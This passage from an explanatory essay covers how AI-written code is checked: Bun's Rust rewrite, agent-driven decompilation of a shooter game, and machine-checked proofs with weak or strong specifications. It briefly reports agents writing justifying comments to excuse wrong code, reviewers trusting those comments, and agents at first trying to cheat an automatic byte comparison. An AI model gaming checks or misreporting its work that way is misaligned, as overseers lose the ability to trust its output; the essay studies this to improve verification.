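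That is far more evidence than most projects have, and 19 known regressions still got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, Bun's assertions always ran the code inside them. The Rust assertions that replaced them run only in debug builds, not in the release builds that users receive. One contained a call that registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading sometimes failed in release builds although it worked in debug builds.

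Another regression came partly from an old fault that the rewrite carried over. The Zig program had room for 8.4 million file names, and its code contained an off-by-one error that caused no known trouble at that size. The agents copied the error and also left in place a temporary value that reduced the limit to 270,272 names. Real projects exceeded that limit, and the copied error then made the program crash. The test suite used to approve the rewrite had missed the error in both versions.

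One test required Bun to report an error when a configuration file had 25,000 levels of nesting, but that error was only an accident of the old implementation. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, including a memory leak of about 3 megabytes each time a program bundled its files. Requiring the two versions to behave identically would have ruled out all of those fixes.

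The rewrite has been used extensively since June 2026, when Anthropic began shipping it in Claude Code. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the Claude Code program. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, which is good evidence that the features Claude Code uses work, but weaker evidence about the rest of Bun.

A reference program also helps only on inputs where someone compares its behavior with the new program's. Cloudflare modeled vinext on Next.js, but vinext's tests never sent two requests at once, so they could not reveal that it mixed up users' sessions.

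### Rebuilding games from finished programs

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can use a stricter comparison. Players get a game as machine code, compiled from source code that the studio usually keeps private. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) describes *matching decompilation*, in which hobbyists try to write source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes.

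If this check finds that a function's bytes are identical to the original's, the rebuilt function will do what the original did in every situation, including those no player has reached, so nobody has to choose test inputs. An agent gets a clear pass or fail without a person judging its work. TechSpot credits this check with much of the recent progress, along with better tools and years of earlier work by volunteers. The method also preserves the original's bugs, since correcting one would change the bytes.

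One project began without such a check, so it gives a rough before-and-after comparison. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* (2026) identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009). In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, and they got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the team concluded from this progress that the code was good.

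The code was readable but, in Heumann's words, "semantically wrong". The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic as unnecessary, and replaced quick reads from memory with searches that took far longer. The game still ran, so anyone who judged it by starting it and loading a map would have been satisfied.

The reviewing agent could have compared the code with the original game, but Heumann had never defined what counted as correct. The team also wanted to modernize the game, so some differences were acceptable. When the agents that wrote the code added comments justifying a difference, the reviewer tended to believe the comments instead of checking. Sumner also saw agents write long comments to excuse workarounds, and he told his reviewers to treat a paragraph of justification as a sign that the code was wrong.

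Heumann then added an automatic comparison that returned a pass or a fail for each function. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents at first tried to cheat it. The rebuilt game now contains 99% of the original's functions, and 83% match byte for byte. The functions that don't match may still be correct, because different machine instructions can do the same thing.

### What a proof establishes

Most new software has no original to copy, and property tests only sample its inputs. A *machine-checked proof* can cover all of them. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, describes verified code as having three parts: an implementation, a formal specification and a proof that the first satisfies the second. If S(*x*, *y*) means that *y* is an acceptable output for input *x*, the proof establishes that

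S(*x*, P(*x*)) holds for every valid *x*.

A program called a proof checker verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. Verification systems differ in how much of the proof the programmer writes. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints that have no effect when the program runs. In Lean, the programmer writes commands that guide the system through the proof.

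For the shipping function, S could be the one-line rule from the section on oracles. No valid proof exists for the faulty function. A proof for the corrected function would cover every possible total, not just the 200 inputs counted earlier. It would also replace the tests and the argument about whether there were enough of them. But the proof would not cover free shipping for staff, which the owner wanted but never wrote down.

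### A specification that an empty list satisfies

A proof can be perfectly valid and still establish almost nothing. Suppose someone asks for a verified sorting function and writes a single requirement, that the output must be in order. The following Lean program meets it:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
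```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that no item in the output is larger than a later one. An empty list has no items to compare, so the theorem is true and its proof takes one step.

Adding requirements helps, but it is easy to stop too early. The table shows what four specifications would allow a function to return for the list 3, 1, 3, which should become 1, 3, 3:

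| Specification | A wrong output that it accepts |
| --- | --- |
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, with as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | 1, 3 |
| In order, with every value as often as in the input | None |

The faulty function from *PBT-Bench* returns 1, 3, so someone could prove that a function meets the third specification even though it loses data. The second specification is also weaker than it sounds, because a function that returned only zeros would always satisfy it.

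Even the last specification sets no limit on time or memory. If the function sorts orders by date, a user may expect orders from the same day to stay in their previous sequence, and the specification doesn't require that either.

Specifications can also be too strict. If a network has two equally short routes, a specification that accepts only one of them makes some correct programs impossible to verify. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code in Lean, therefore calls for specifications that are both sound and complete. As with oracles, this means they accept only correct results and accept all of them. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is complete but far from sound, because it also accepts ordered lists with the wrong elements.

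### Models that write specifications and proofs

*CLEVER* (2025) tests whether a model can turn an ordinary description into verified code. Its 161 problems come from HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises mentioned earlier. For each one, the model has to complete four steps:

1. It writes a formal specification in Lean from a description in ordinary language.
2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a person.
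3. It writes the program.
4. It proves that the program satisfies the hidden specification.

The second step catches weak specifications. The specification "in order" accepts an empty list where the full specification does not, so nobody can prove the two equivalent. In the last step, the program has to satisfy the person's specification, so a model can't make the proof easier by writing a weaker one.

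CLEVER's specifications also had to avoid giving away the answer. If a specification calculates the correct output, a model can copy that calculation and submit it as the program. CLEVER's specifications therefore state conditions that Lean cannot settle by calculation alone, so the model has to find its own way to meet them.

Results from early 2026 cover only parts of this process. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, cites Goedel-Code-Prover, which proved 54.0% of the programs correct, while leading general-purpose reasoning models proved at most 23.6%. Another model had already written those programs and people had checked them, so the figures measure only the last step, proving. They are also dated, because stronger models have come out since.

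Most other benchmarks, including AlgoVeri, supply the formal specification and leave the model to write code, a proof or both. They can show that proving is becoming easier, but not whether models can work out what to prove. The agents that Zhong and colleagues tested often failed at a similar task, turning written requirements into checks.

CLEVER can measure this step only because a person has written each specification. If that person made a mistake, a model that wrote the right specification would fail the equivalence proof, and one that made the same mistake would pass. A user with a new request has no hidden specification to compare with.

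### Faults that lay outside the proof

Researchers have found faults in verified software too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found by differential testing, in which the researchers generated random programs and compared the results from several compilers. One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Early on, CompCert sometimes produced wrong code because of faults in a part that the proof didn't yet cover. After its developers fixed these and extended the proof, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further wrong code. Every other compiler the researchers tested sometimes produced wrong code.

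Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three formally verified systems in which several computers work together. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as code that reads files or handles network messages. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools.

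In the notation from the first section, a proof shows that the program P satisfies the specification S. It does not show that the assumptions about the program's environment, W, are true, or that S and W together guarantee the real requirement, R. For example, a proof may assume that the disk returns what the program stored there, or that a message arrives in one piece. If such an assumption is false, the program can fail even though the theorem is still true.

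Both studies also support verification, since the researchers looked hard for faults in the verified parts and found few or none. Testers can use these results to focus their search on the limits of what the proof covers and on the wording of the specification.

### How far proof could spread

The main argument for expecting much more verified software is that models could make proofs less expensive. Few teams could afford to write them by hand. If a model writes the proof, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, because the checker rejects it. Nobody needs to read the proof, and for some programs nobody needs to read the code either. For example, the full specification for sorting takes one sentence, while a fast sorting function can be long and intricate. According to VERINA, projects in diverse fields already use Lean to verify production code, although its first main users were mathematicians.

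Proof also suits the security rules that example-based tests handle badly. For the document service, a team could prove that a download succeeds only if the user owns the document. That theorem would cover all the forbidden downloads counted earlier. If an agent later changed the code in a way that broke the rule, the proof would fail. The theorem is also short enough for the owner of the service to read, unlike a long list of tests.

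The first objection to proving a restriction on who can download files is that the restriction can leave out other requirements. A service that refused every download would satisfy it, so the team also needs a rule that owners can download their own files. If the service later gains an export feature, the theorem about downloads won't cover it, and a person will have to spot the gap because the proof checker won't detect it.

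Many programs also have no short specification. Anyone who wanted to verify all of Bun would first have to write down how a JavaScript tool should behave in a vast number of situations, including quirks that other people's programs rely on. That document might be as hard to check as the code. Zhong and colleagues make a related objection to the benchmarks, which require code in a verification language and hand-written formal specifications. These requirements limit the benchmarks to standalone functions that don't use the outside libraries real projects depend on.

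Proof will probably spread fastest where mistakes have serious consequences and the rules are stable and easy to state, as with compilers, cryptography and permission checks. It is much less useful to a shop owner who is still deciding how shipping should work. A model can translate the owner's request into a formal rule and prove that the program follows it, but the owner has to read that rule, or a faithful translation of it, to notice that it doesn't mention staff.
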